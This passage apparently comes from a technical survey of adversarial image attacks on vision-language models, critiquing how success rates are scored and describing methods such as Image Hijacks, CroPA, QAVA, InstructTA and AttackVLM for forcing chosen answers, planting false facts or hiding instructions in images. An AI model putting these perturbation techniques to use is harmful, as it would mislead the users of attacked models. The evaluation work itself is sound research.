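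*DarkLLM* (2026) reports the mean rating as well as the success rate. For M-Attack with a single surrogate, it gives a success rate of 65% on GPT-4o and a mean rating of 0.31 over all images. The successes therefore have an average rating of at most 0.31/0.65, or about 0.48, even if every failure was rated zero. If the ratings follow Li and colleagues' scale, that average is below the rating for "same subject".

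The keyword matching rate (KMR) is stricter. Li and colleagues label each target image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o then matches these against the attacked model's description. Words with similar meanings count, so "chew" matches "bite". For a threshold θ, KMR is the share of N images whose description matches at least that fraction of the keywords:

$$\text{KMR}_\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{\text{keywords matched for image } i}{\text{keywords labelled for image } i} \ge \theta\right]$$

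The thresholds are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which Li and colleagues explain as at least one keyword, over half of them, and all of them, but these descriptions don't quite fit the numbers. If an image has five keywords, a single match gives 0.2 and fails at 0.25, so success depends partly on how many keywords the annotators wrote down. If it has four, two matches are exactly half, and papers differ on whether that passes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) applies the same protocol to newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and defines a match as a rate that exceeds the threshold. No rate can exceed 1.0, so at that threshold, if not the others, a rate equal to the threshold must also count.

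Full KMR (the rate at 1.0) is the share of descriptions that contain every keyword of the target image. It doesn't measure whether an attack changed chosen concepts in the source image. An attack could change three chosen concepts perfectly and still have a full KMR of zero. Nie and colleagues seem to have confused the two measures. They cite M-Attack for the claim that changing just three concepts in an image succeeds less than 10% of the time. The figure probably comes from M-Attack's full KMR, which averages 9% over the three models in its main comparison, but M-Attack pushes the entire image towards a target image rather than changing three chosen concepts.

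### Rules based on chosen concepts

Before KMR, several papers checked, by hand or with a keyword list, whether the main object in the model's description was the target's main object. Li and colleagues object that these papers define neither "main object" nor a match clearly enough for anyone else to repeat the check. For example, a description of both animals has no obvious main object.

Nie and colleagues wrote the rule for V-Attack with local changes in mind. A judge receives the source keyword, the target keyword and the model's answer, and gives one of three scores:

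- 0 if the source keyword appears and the target (or a closely related term) does not
- 1 if the target (or a closely related term) appears and the source keyword does not
- 0.5 in every other case, including when both appear or neither does

They score a one-sentence caption this way, and separately score answers to three questions that ask about the source object without naming it, such as "What type of animal is visible in the picture?". Their "attack success rate" is the average score.

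Related terms count as mentions of the target, but only the exact keyword counts as a mention of the source. If this rule is applied literally, with "dog" as the source and "cat" as the target, "a golden retriever on a sofa" scores 0.5 even though the model has made no mistake, and "a cat and a puppy" scores 1. The language model that acts as judge may well apply the rule less literally, but Nie and colleagues give no figures for such cases.

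The strictest of the six rules is the test that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026. They put four questions to the model, each in a new conversation so that it can't see its other answers:

| | Question | Passes if the answer | Needed for strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | What is the main object in this image? | names the target | yes |
| Q2 | Describe this image in one short sentence. | has the target as the main object | no |
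| Q3 | Is there a [target] in this image? | is "yes" | yes |
| Q4 | Is there a [source] in this image? | is "no" | yes |

Q2 doesn't count because, in a free description, the model can choose what to present as the main object. All four answers must also be valid language. Every attacked image then falls into one of four states:

- Degeneration: at least one answer is not valid language.
- Source retention: all answers are valid, but Q3 fails.
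- Partial replacement: all answers are valid and Q3 passes, but Q1 or Q4 fails.
- Complete replacement: all answers are valid, and Q1, Q3 and Q4 pass. This is the strict success rate.

The name "source retention" is misleading because the condition concerns only the target, and "target absent" would be better. At 16/255, PA-Attack led the model to deny the source in 31% of images and to confirm the target in only 10.7%. The model therefore denied the source without confirming the target in at least 20% of images. Each of these images counts as source retention unless an answer was invalid, even though the model answered that the source was gone.

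### The four descriptions under every rule

For KMR, suppose the target image has the keywords "cat", "sleeping", "car" and "snow". For the strict test, suppose the model's answers to all four questions agree with its description. The entries for CLIP similarity and M-Attack's ASR are the results we would expect from the definitions, since both scores depend on a network's output.

| Rule | Swap | Both animals | New scene | Toy |
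|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity to the target text | middling | middling | highest | lowest |
| Main object | pass | unclear | pass | fail |
| Similarity rating above 0.3 | pass | probably pass | pass | fail |
| KMR at 0.25 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| KMR at 0.5 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| KMR at 1.0 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| V-Attack's score | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strict test | complete replacement | partial replacement | complete replacement | source retention |

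Only V-Attack's score and the strict test reliably distinguish a description that replaces the dog from one that mentions both animals. The other rules don't check for the source concept, so a description that still mentions the dog can pass. M-Attack also instructs its judge not to penalize extra information, which here includes the dog.

None of these rules scores the swap higher than the new scene, so none measures whether the rest of the scene is preserved. Both descriptions get the same result under V-Attack's score and the strict test, while the whole-target rules give the new scene the better result. With a KMR threshold of 0.5 or above, the swap fails even though it is the only description the attacker wanted, and the new scene passes even though the sofa and the woman have disappeared.

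Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues set out to make the model report a whole target image, so their scoring didn't need to check whether the rest of the original scene was preserved. Their success rates therefore aren't evidence of control over a single concept. The missing check matters more for V-Attack, because Nie and colleagues do claim such control. Their evidence for preservation is a handful of example descriptions in which the rest of the scene is still correct, but the score would be the same if it weren't. Adding a few questions about the rest of the scene would test preservation with little extra work.

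A single description can't show consistency, so CLIP similarity, M-Attack's ASR and KMR don't measure it. Nie and colleagues ask three further questions but average the scores, so a success on one question can offset a failure on another. The strict test is better because it requires the same image to pass three differently worded questions, though three is still few.

### What an average of half marks can mean

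V-Attack's rule gives 0.5 to a model that reports both animals and also to one that reports a stuffed toy. In one of Nie and colleagues' own scoring examples, the source is an elephant and the target is a rhinoceros. The model answered "dinosaur" to all three questions, and the image scored 0.5 although no answer named the target. In another example, which aims to turn bananas into apples, the three answers named an apple, a leaf and bananas. They scored 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.5.

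The average therefore says little about how often the full substitution works. Let a be the share of answers that score 1, and b the share that score 0.5. The average is

$$S = a + \tfrac{1}{2}b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = 2(S - a).$$

Since b can't be negative, a is at most S. Since a + b can't exceed 1, we also have 2S − a ≤ 1, so a is at least 2S − 1. Together,

$$\max(0,\, 2S - 1) \;\le\; a \;\le\; S.$$

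V-Attack averages about 0.56, so the share of answers that fully make the substitution could be anywhere from 12% to 56%. It is 12% if all the other answers get half marks, and 56% if they all still name only the source.

When the average is 0.5 or less, the lower bound on the rate of full success is zero. Nie and colleagues give twelve averages for recent commercial models, and ten are below 0.5, so those ten averages would be possible even if no answer made the full substitution. The paper shows examples of full substitution, and the true rates are probably well inside the bounds, but the bounds are too wide to determine how the attacks rank. On captions, M-Attack averaged 0.450, which allows 0% to 45% full success, and V-Attack averaged 0.567, which allows 13% to 57%. Reporting the shares of 1, 0.5 and 0 separately would settle the ranking, and the judge has already produced the scores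 needed to do so.

### Any wrong answer versus the intended one

Some papers count any departure from the correct answer as a success. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) evaluates attacks that have no target, and reports the share of answers that a judge rates as no longer matching the image. Because all four sample descriptions would count, and so would complete nonsense, this share is a good measure of disruption but a poor measure of the attacker's control over the answer.

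*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) added perturbations with a budget of 16/255 to ordinary photographs to try to make open VLMs produce a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in reply to harmless questions. It scored each answer in two ways: how far it moved from the answer for the clean image, and whether any part of the target appeared, from a loosely related word up to the exact phrase. Of 6,615 pairs of answers, 66.4% differed according to a simple text comparison, and a judge considered 46.6% substantially or completely different. Only 50 pairs (0.76%) contained anything related to the target, and 2 contained the exact phrase.

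The ratio of roughly 90 to 1 is particular to this attack, which passes the target through a second network that partly erases it. An exact phrase is also harder to produce than a concept. The 66.4% rate isn't typical of any single model, because a third of the pairs came from BLIP-2, whose answers never changed, while the other models' answers changed at least 99% of the time. The gap is smaller but still large for attacks that aim at an image's meaning. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that M-Attack fools one VLM 73.3% of the time and reaches the target 23.1% of the time.

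### How far to trust the judge

Nearly all of these rates depend on a language model's judgment. In Li and colleagues' version of KMR, for example, GPT-4o decides which words match. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) presents KMR as a "judgment-free cross-check" on scores that need a judge, but that description would fit plain string matching, not Li and colleagues' version.

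Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of the outputs by hand for consistency but report no agreement rate. For a set of 100 images, that is about 20 answers per attack and model. Even if the reviewers had found no errors in 20 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

Nie and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick the source and target, write the questions and score the answers. It was also one of the attacked models. To check the scoring, they repeated it with Qwen-Max, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3. For each attacked model and task, the four judges' averages differ by at most 0.033. GPT-4o gave its own captions an average of 0.668, while Grok 3 gave the same captions 0.645 and Gemini 2.5 gave them 0.678, so there's no sign that GPT-4o favours its own captions.

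This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on which judge applies the rule, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct. The comparison covers only averages, and two judges can both average 0.5 while disagreeing about every answer. All four judges also had the same instructions, so they would presumably all give "dinosaur" half marks.

Liu and Lao compared their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with what they call a human labeller, but the labeller was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two reached a Cohen's κ of 0.77 on whether the target appeared. This statistic corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that chance alone would produce:

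$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A κ of 0.77 is usually considered substantial agreement. However, injection is so rare in their data that a typical sample of 100 pairs would contain about one case, so they added ten known cases. Agreement on injection was therefore measured on little more than those ten cases.

Zhang and colleagues used one judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and say they didn't validate it against human annotation. Relying on an unvalidated judge is less risky here than elsewhere, since two of the three questions that count have one-word answers. The judge still has discretion over what counts as a synonym in Q1 and what counts as valid language.

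Human validation of the judge also has to use answers from attacked models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which studied judges that detect harmful text, found that a judge can agree well with people on ordinary outputs but not on outputs produced under attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* gives its judge the clean image and the model's answers but never the attacked image, which could mislead the judge too. It also uses a judge with a different architecture from the attacked model.

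If people have labelled a sample of answers, a tester can correct the judge's rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Let q₁ be the share of true successes that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of true failures that it rejects (its specificity). If the true success rate is θ, the judge will report

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

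Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true successes (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of failures (its specificity), and reports a success rate of 13%. The corrected rate is (0.13 + 0.90 − 1)/0.85, or about 3.5%, so most of the reported successes are failures that the judge accepted. If the judge rejected 99% of failures and reported the same rate, the corrected rate would be 12.8%. When successes are rare, as they are under full KMR, specificity matters far more than sensitivity, and a judge told to be generous about synonyms is likely to have low specificity.

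The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using one set of labelled answers to correct the rates of several models, because a judge can make different errors on each. The same caution applies to attacks. One attack may make the model's answers fluent but wrong while another makes them vague, and there's no reason to expect the judge to score both equally accurately.

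### The score for an unaltered image

A success rate means little without the rate that the same rule gives on unaltered images. CLIP similarity shows this best. Zhao and colleagues' transfer attack raised BLIP's average from 0.450 to 0.755, but it raised LLaVA's only from 0.388 to 0.400, so LLaVA's final score alone would overstate the effect. The starting point also varies between models, so only the change within one model is meaningful. In *SGHA-Attack*, unaltered images score as low as 0.29 on one model and as high as 0.45 on another. M-Attack raises the first model's average to only 0.34, well below the second model's score without an attack.

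Papers often omit the baseline, the rate at which unaltered images would count as successes, but weak attacks give a rough idea of it. Zhang and colleagues report no pass rates for unaltered images. At a budget of 1/255, PA-Attack barely affected the model, which denied the source in only 0.4% of images but answered "yes" to Q3 in 8.1%. Photographs often contain more than their main subject, so the target may really be there, or the model may be too ready to agree. Either way, the 35% that Zhang and colleagues' own attack reached on Q3 at 2/255 probably includes several percentage points that the attack did not cause. The strict success rate is much less likely to be inflated this way, because an unaltered image would also have to pass Q1 and Q4, and PA-Attack's strict rate was zero at every budget.

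In practice, weak attacks score low under V-Attack's rule. The weakest attack in Nie and colleagues' comparison averaged below 0.05 on both captions and questions, so answers like "golden retriever" can't account for much of the 0.56 score. On GPT-4o, the attacks that hardly worked met KMR's 0.25 threshold on 2% to 9% of images and never matched all the keywords.

### Sampling error

M-Attack's full KMR of 13% on GPT-4o is 13 successes in 100 images. A different 100 images would have given a different number, and a confidence interval shows by how much. For n images and an observed rate p̂, the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1, is

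$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 13 in 100 it runs from about 8% to 21%. The 11% that M-Attack achieved on Gemini 2.0 is well within this range, so those two figures don't show that either model is more robust. To narrow the interval to about 3 points either way, a tester would need some 480 images.

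The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which images were sampled. M-Attack's ASR of 95% on 100 images has an interval of 89% to 98%, but on 1,000 images the rate at the same threshold was 86.8%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference. Li and colleagues compared step sizes, crop sizes and surrogates in experiments on 100 images, so the settings they chose may have suited those images better than the larger set. The larger set may also be harder to attack.

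The n in the formula has to be the number of independent cases. Nie and colleagues ask three questions about each of 300 photographs, but the 900 answers carry less information than 900 separate images would, because an attack that fails on one question will often fail on the others. Liu and Lao's 6,615 pairs come from seven clean images. An interval computed with n = 6,615 would be very narrow but almost useless for predicting results on an eighth image.

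### Checklist for a reported success rate

1. Find the exact rule and threshold. If the rate comes from similarity ratings, look for the rate at 0.5 or higher.
2. Check whether the target was a whole image or a single concept. A whole-image rate isn't evidence of control over one concept.
3. Look for separate rates for injection, removal and preservation, and for the number of differently worded questions that each image had to pass.
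4. If the rate is an average with half marks, ask for the share of full successes. Without it, use the bounds 2S − 1 and S.
5. Compare the rate with the score for unaltered images on the same model.
6. Find out which judge scored the answers, whether it saw the attacked image, and how often people agreed with it on answers from attacked models.
7. Count the independent images and compute the interval.
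8. Note the budget and the attacker's access to the model, and compare only rates for which both are the same.

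## Forcing a chosen answer, and why it fails when the question changes

The VLM attack most similar to the classifier attack starts with one question and one written answer. The attacker changes the image until the model gives that answer. This works well at small budgets, but it controls only the text of that answer, so the model may still recognise the dog when the user asks something else.

### The token-by-token loss

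Let q be the question and y₁ to y_K the tokens of the answer that the attacker wants. The loss adds up how improbable each token is:

$$L(\delta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y_k \mid x+\delta,\; q,\; y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Suppose the target is "A cat on a sofa" and the image is still the unaltered photograph of the dog. The model might assign these probabilities:

| Word | A | cat | on | a | sofa |
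|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| −log p | 0.22 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The loss is 8.44, and "cat" accounts for 82% of it. The other words are already likely because of the grammar and because the image contains a sofa.

Each probability is computed as if the model had already written the target's earlier words. This is called teacher forcing, and it lets the attacker compute the whole loss in one pass. When the model answers a real user, it continues from its own words instead. If it opens with "This photo" rather than "A", the loss did not measure what it is likely to write next. An attacker can therefore reach a low loss and still not get the target answer.

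### Early results with fixed strings

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, applied this loss to OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with a CLIP encoder. Each image came with only a generic text cue, "Output:", and an attack succeeded if the reply contained the exact target caption. With 500 steps per image, the caption "Please reset your password" appeared for 52% of images at a budget of 1/255 and for 100% at 4/255. A longer sentence, about side effects after a vaccination, appeared for 4% and 84% at the same budgets.

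Forcing a particular text takes much more computation than spoiling a caption. With pixel changes limited to 1/255, ten steps of an untargeted attack lowered the CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, from about 84 to 39. The targeted attack never succeeded in ten steps. It succeeded 12% of the time after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000, so a low success rate after few steps may only mean that the attacker stopped early.

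A request to reset a password doesn't describe anything that could be in a photograph. The result is strong evidence that a tiny perturbation can control OpenFlamingo's output after one cue, but not that it changes what the model recognizes in the image.

### A fixed string is easier than a false fact

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) wanted the effect to hold whatever the user wrote. They attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA and summed the loss over many user inputs, drawn from 52,000 general instructions unrelated to the image. They then tested each image on 1,000 held-out instructions and required the reply to match the chosen string exactly.

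Bailey and colleagues also tried to make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were now in Rome. There is no single target text for this, because the right reply depends on the question. So they gave the model a written prompt saying the tower was in Rome, recorded its probabilities for every next token, and optimised the image to produce the same probabilities without the prompt. They tested the image on 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower is, such as which river runs beside it, and judged the replies by hand.

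| Budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | 0% | 94% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| False fact | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 85% |

When the prompt contained the false statement as ordinary text, the model answered all 20 questions consistently with it, so the failures at small budgets weren't due to the model rejecting the false statement. Twenty questions are a coarse test, but the gap at 4/255 is far too wide for that to matter.

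In another of Bailey and colleagues' experiments, an image made LLaVA repeat the user's own text inside a fixed template. This worked in 80% of cases at 4/255, which is evidence that an image can control a model's answers even when the required output changes with each prompt. But copying is a simple rule, and every training example demonstrated it. The training data was less useful for teaching the false fact, because most of the 52,000 instructions have the same answer wherever the Eiffel Tower is. (Bailey and colleagues added many copies of requests like "Repeat your previous sentence", which at least bring the hidden statement into the reply.) An attacker who trained on hundreds of questions about the tower might do better than 0%. The table therefore probably overstates how much harder the false fact is, although it is almost certainly harder.

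The photograph of the dog is more like the false fact, because many different answers have to be consistent with "There is a cat on the sofa."

### How the answer can change while the dog remains

A toy model with two features shows why forcing the answer to one question need not change the answer to another. Let d be the evidence for a dog in the visual tokens, and s some other feature that happens to favour the word "cat" after the question "What animal is this?". Suppose the model answers "cat" to that question when s − 2d is positive, and "yes" to "Is there a dog?" when 2d is positive. In the clean image, d = 1 and s = 0, so the scores are −2 and 2, and the model answers "dog" and "yes".

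The attack raises s − 2d. If each step moves both features by the same amount, then when s has risen to 0.7 and d has fallen to 0.3, the first score is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the model now answers "cat". The second score is 0.6, so the model still answers "yes" when asked whether there is a dog.

The loss removed some of the evidence for the dog, but only because that helped produce the first answer. Once that answer is secure, almost no gradient remains to remove the rest. In their output-text baseline, Zhang and colleagues stop as soon as every target token is the most probable one, because further optimisation made the model's language worse. This is sensible for forcing a word, but it can stop the attack while evidence for the dog remains.

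Real models have thousands of features per visual token, so an attacker can choose from many features like s. Some of these may have nothing to do with "cat" in any other context. Bailey and colleagues say they aim to hide instructions in an image, and contrast this with attacks that change what the image appears to contain.

### Optimising over many prompts

In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a forced answer carries over to other prompts. They tried to force the answer "unknown" with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and counted only exact matches. They tested three open VLMs with general questions about images, questions about the particular image, and requests for a one-word label or a caption.

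An image that they had optimised on a single prompt made OpenFlamingo answer "unknown" only 22% of the time. The obvious remedy is to sum the loss over several prompts. Their own method, CroPA, also changes the prompts during the attack. It adds a perturbation δ_t to the vectors that represent the prompt's words, and chooses it to make the target answer less likely:

$$\min_{\delta_v}\; \max_{\delta_t}\; L\big(f(x_v+\delta_v,\; x_t+\delta_t),\, T\big)$$

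Here x_v is the image, x_t the prompt and T the target text. The image has to produce T even for the least favourable version of each prompt. At test time Luo and colleagues drop δ_t and use ordinary prompts. The average success rates on OpenFlamingo were:

| Prompts used in the attack | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over prompts | 22% | 56% | 62% | 57% | 60% |
| CroPA | 44% | 70% | 74% | 75% | 77% |

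Using more than about ten prompts improves both methods only a little. Part of CroPA's advantage comes from its altered prompt vectors, which can take values that no real sentence produces. Luo and colleagues found that the nearest word to each altered vector was always the original word.

CroPA's success varied widely between tasks. With ten prompts, it succeeded on 98% of questions about the particular image but only 34% of caption requests. Success also depended on the target text, averaging 87% for "metaphor" and 55% for "not sure", although "not sure" is a far more natural reply to a question about a picture. *Revisiting CroPA*, a 2025 reproducibility study, retests the claim about different target texts and discusses trade-offs between transfer across prompts and transfer across models or images.

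CroPA tries to make the model give the same chosen string in answer to every prompt. If that string were "cat" instead of "unknown", a fully successful attack would make the model answer "cat" to "What animal is this?", "Is there a dog?" and "What colour is the sofa?". Only the first answer fits a scene with a cat in it. Greater success of this kind moves an attacker further from controlling a concept, because the model's answers no longer depend on the question or on the rest of the image. An attacker could instead pair every question with its own correct answer about the imagined cat and sum those losses, but Luo and colleagues did not try this.

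### Wrong answers to unknown questions

*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) computes the loss on the connector's output instead of the answer. The main model in its experiments, InstructBLIP, has a connector called a Q-Former, which takes both the image and the question as input and outputs 32 vectors for the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector doesn't receive the question, so the visual tokens are the same for every question. QAVA picks questions at random from a large dataset, whether or not they suit the image. For each question, it maximizes the mean squared difference between the Q-Former's outputs for the attacked image and the clean one.

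The test used 32 photographs with 50 questions each, at a budget of 8/255. The VQA score, which measures agreement with ten human answers per question, was 78.0 for clean images. A lower score means a stronger attack:

| Questions used in the attack | Loss on the answer text | Loss on the Q-Former's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random question | 62.8 | 45.7 |
| 10 random questions | 57.6 | 44.9 |
| 25 random questions | 54.5 | 44.1 |
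| The 50 test questions themselves | 42.4 | 44.4 |

An attack that applies the loss to the answer text depends heavily on which questions it uses. Even with 25 random questions, it left the model scoring 12 points higher than an attack given the test questions. When the loss was applied to the connector, the choice of questions made hardly any difference, and a single irrelevant one was nearly enough. Zhang, Xie and colleagues say they can't yet explain why irrelevant questions work so well. A plausible reason is that most of the Q-Former's output about a photograph is the same for any question, so damage done under one question also affects the others.

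The attack also impaired captioning, a task it had not used. The model's CIDEr score fell from 160.5 to 16.9.

QAVA aims only at wrong answers. Its loss measures distance from the clean image and includes no target such as a cat, so the model could end up anywhere. Many answers also stay correct under the attack. The score on yes/no questions fell from 94 to 74, though a model can get many of those right by guessing. The two columns show that an attack on the vectors that enter the language model generalises across questions far better than an attack on one answer. This matters for control because an attacker can also aim such vectors at a target.

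### Inferred instructions

*InstructTA* does this. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker knows the model's image encoder but not its language model or the user's instruction. The attacker starts with a target text and uses a text-to-image generator to make a target image from it. The attacker then uses GPT-4 to generate a plausible instruction for which the target text would be a reasonable reply, and to rephrase that instruction for a total of ten versions. The attacker optimises the perturbation to minimise the squared distance between the Q-Former's outputs for the attacked image and the target image, each computed with a randomly chosen version of the instruction. A second term in the objective increases the similarity between the attacked image and the target text in the shared embedding space of CLIP or a similar model.

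The test had 1,000 photographs, each with a target text that described some other photograph, at a budget of 8/255. GPT-4 judged whether the model's reply and the target text described the same objects or things. It accepted at most 4 of the 1,000 replies for unaltered images. For attacked images the success rates were:

| BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM | LLaVA-1.5 | Otter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
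| 51.9% | 30.0% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The first three models have the same image encoder as the InstructBLIP components that the attack used to compute its main term. The other three have different encoders, which the attack used only in its CLIP-style term. Knowing the encoder isn't enough, since the rate on MiniGPT-4 is less than a third of that on BLIP-2.

The rephrased instructions contributed little to the full attack. It succeeded on BLIP-2 50.4% of the time with one instruction, 51.9% with ten and 52.9% with fifty, and these differences are within sampling error for 1,000 images. Rephrasing seems to matter more when the attack omits the CLIP-style term, since the success rate was then 47.2% with rephrasing and 32.4% without it.

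Unlike CroPA and QAVA, InstructTA aims at a chosen meaning, but that meaning is of a whole scene. All eleven instructions in the test ask for a description of the picture, such as "What is taking place in this scenario?" and "Provide a description of the image below." Wang, Ma and colleagues also shuffled the instructions so that each target text met an instruction other than its own, and the rate on BLIP-2 was 56.1%. The attack therefore tolerates a change of wording. It remains open whether the model would also answer other kinds of questions in line with the target, such as whether the original object is present or what colour it is.

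### Detecting dependence on the question

An evaluator can find out what kind of control an attack has by asking the same attacked image questions at increasing distance from the one that the attacker used. For the dog on the sofa, with "What is the main object in this image?" as the attacker's question and "cat" as the target, the replies would look roughly like this:

| Question | One forced answer | Same string for everything | Dog changed into a cat |
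|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main object in this image? | cat | cat | cat |
| Which animal is on the sofa? | cat or dog | cat | cat |
| Is there a dog in this image? | yes | cat | no |
| What breed is her pet? | golden retriever | cat | tabby |
| What colour is the sofa? | brown | cat | brown |
| What is 7 + 5? | 12 | cat | 12 |

The first row doesn't distinguish the three cases, so a paper that reports only that row has not tested for control over a concept. The second row checks whether the result depends on the question's wording. The questions about the dog and the breed are the most informative, because the words "main object" and "cat" don't help answer them. The last two rows detect an attack that forces its output whatever the question is, and the arithmetic question does so without relying on the image.

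The test questions need to differ in content, not only in wording. Eleven ways to request a description count as one question. The test should also include small changes of format. Zhang and colleagues optimised their output-text baseline on exactly the question in the first row but tested it with an added sentence, "Answer with only the object name." They found that the baseline did well on questions about the main object and the target's presence, but poorly on free descriptions and on getting the model to deny the source. On video, at 2/255 and two frames per second, the model's answers confirmed the target in 60% of cases, denied the source in 29%, and passed the strict test in 6%.

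A useful figure to report is the drop in the attack's success rate from the attacker's own question to each group of new ones. If a model says "cat" for 90% of images on the first question but denies that there is a dog for only 25% on new ones, the 65-point drop measures how much of the apparent control is limited to the first question. Evaluators should compute both rates on the same images, after saving each as an ordinary 8-bit file, because rounding the pixel values can undo a forced answer that was only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

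### Does reasoning expose the error?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could make it harder to force an answer, because the loss covers the words of the answer but not the reasoning before it. If the reasoning mentions floppy ears and a long muzzle, for example, the answer "cat" would contradict it.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, found that step-by-step reasoning made three VLMs only modestly more robust to existing attacks. They then designed an attack that bypasses the reasoning, and it misled the models considerably more often than the earlier attacks did. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore a weak defence against an attacker with access to the model's weights.

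More recent evidence on why reasoning helps so little comes from unaltered images. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) started a model's reasoning with one false statement about the image, such as the wrong colour for a cap, and let the model continue. They tested ten open reasoning models and counted only questions that a model could answer correctly by itself. With a neutral opening sentence, the models still got 94% of questions about natural scenes right. With a false one, they recovered in 50% of cases and adopted the false claim in 46%. When a written description replaced the image, they recovered in 86%. Recovery rates on images varied widely between models, from 84% for Gemma-4-26B to 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL.

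Recovery was no better, at 47.5%, on questions that a model had answered with more than 99% probability, so uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain the failures to recover. The models that went along with the false claim still attended to the right object while they reasoned, but they almost never questioned the claim. Recovery was even rarer when the claim was phrased as an observation ("Looking at the image, ..."), which is how a model would naturally phrase its own misperception.

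If a perturbation gets "cat" into the first line of the reasoning, the model may well repeat it to the end, even if the visual tokens still contain plenty of evidence for a dog. This is an inference from clean images and from sentences that Lyu and colleagues inserted, mostly about colours, materials and states. The model might catch a wrong animal more easily than a wrong colour, but the attack also weakens the evidence it would need to correct the mistake.

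It is useful for an evaluator to read the reasoning in any case, because a chain that mentions fur "typical of a retriever" before it concludes "cat" shows, without a further question, that the source is still there. Prompting the model to check its claims is of limited help, because in Lyu and colleagues' experiments it also led models to reject true statements. Fine-tuning on examples of successful recovery worked better, and the fine-tuned models also checked the false claim when it was phrased in a way that the training had not included.

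## Matching a whole target image, and what its high success rates measure

An attack that forces a particular answer depends on the question, because the question is part of the loss. An attacker can leave the question out by attacking only the image encoder. In LLaVA-1.5 the visual tokens are the same whatever the user asks, so a change to them can affect every answer. The attacker usually chooses a target image, such as one of a cat asleep on a snow-covered car, and changes the source photograph until a CLIP encoder gives it almost the same summary vector as the target. Some of the highest published success rates against commercial VLMs come from such attacks, but those rates measure resemblance to a whole scene, not control over any object in it.

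### A target sentence or a target image

Zhao and colleagues brought this approach to large VLMs in 2023, with an attack that later papers call AttackVLM. Let f be the image encoder of a surrogate such as CLIP, g its text encoder, and c a target sentence. Text matching raises the similarity between the attacked image and the sentence:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; f(x+\delta)^\top g(c)$$

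Image matching first has a text-to-image generator h draw the sentence, and then compares two images:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; f(x+\delta)^\top f(h(c))$$

The attacker needs only the picture, not gradients from the generator. Either version takes less than a second per image with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of projected gradient descent.

Text matching looks like the more direct route, and on the surrogate it wins easily. With CLIP ViT-B/32, the cosine between the attacked image and the target sentence averaged 0.570 after text matching and 0.302 after image matching. On other models the order reverses. The table shows how similar each model's answer was to the target sentence, on the CLIP-based scale described earlier:

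| Attacked model | Unaltered image | Text matching | Image matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

Neither text matching nor image matching achieves much on Img2Prompt and LLaVA. The text-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals for all five text encoders used in the average, so one row is probably a copying error, but image matching also scores higher on the other four models. Scores rise further when the attacker can query the attacked model and estimate gradients from its answers. For LLaVA, queries that started from the image-matching result raised the score from 0.400 to 0.542.

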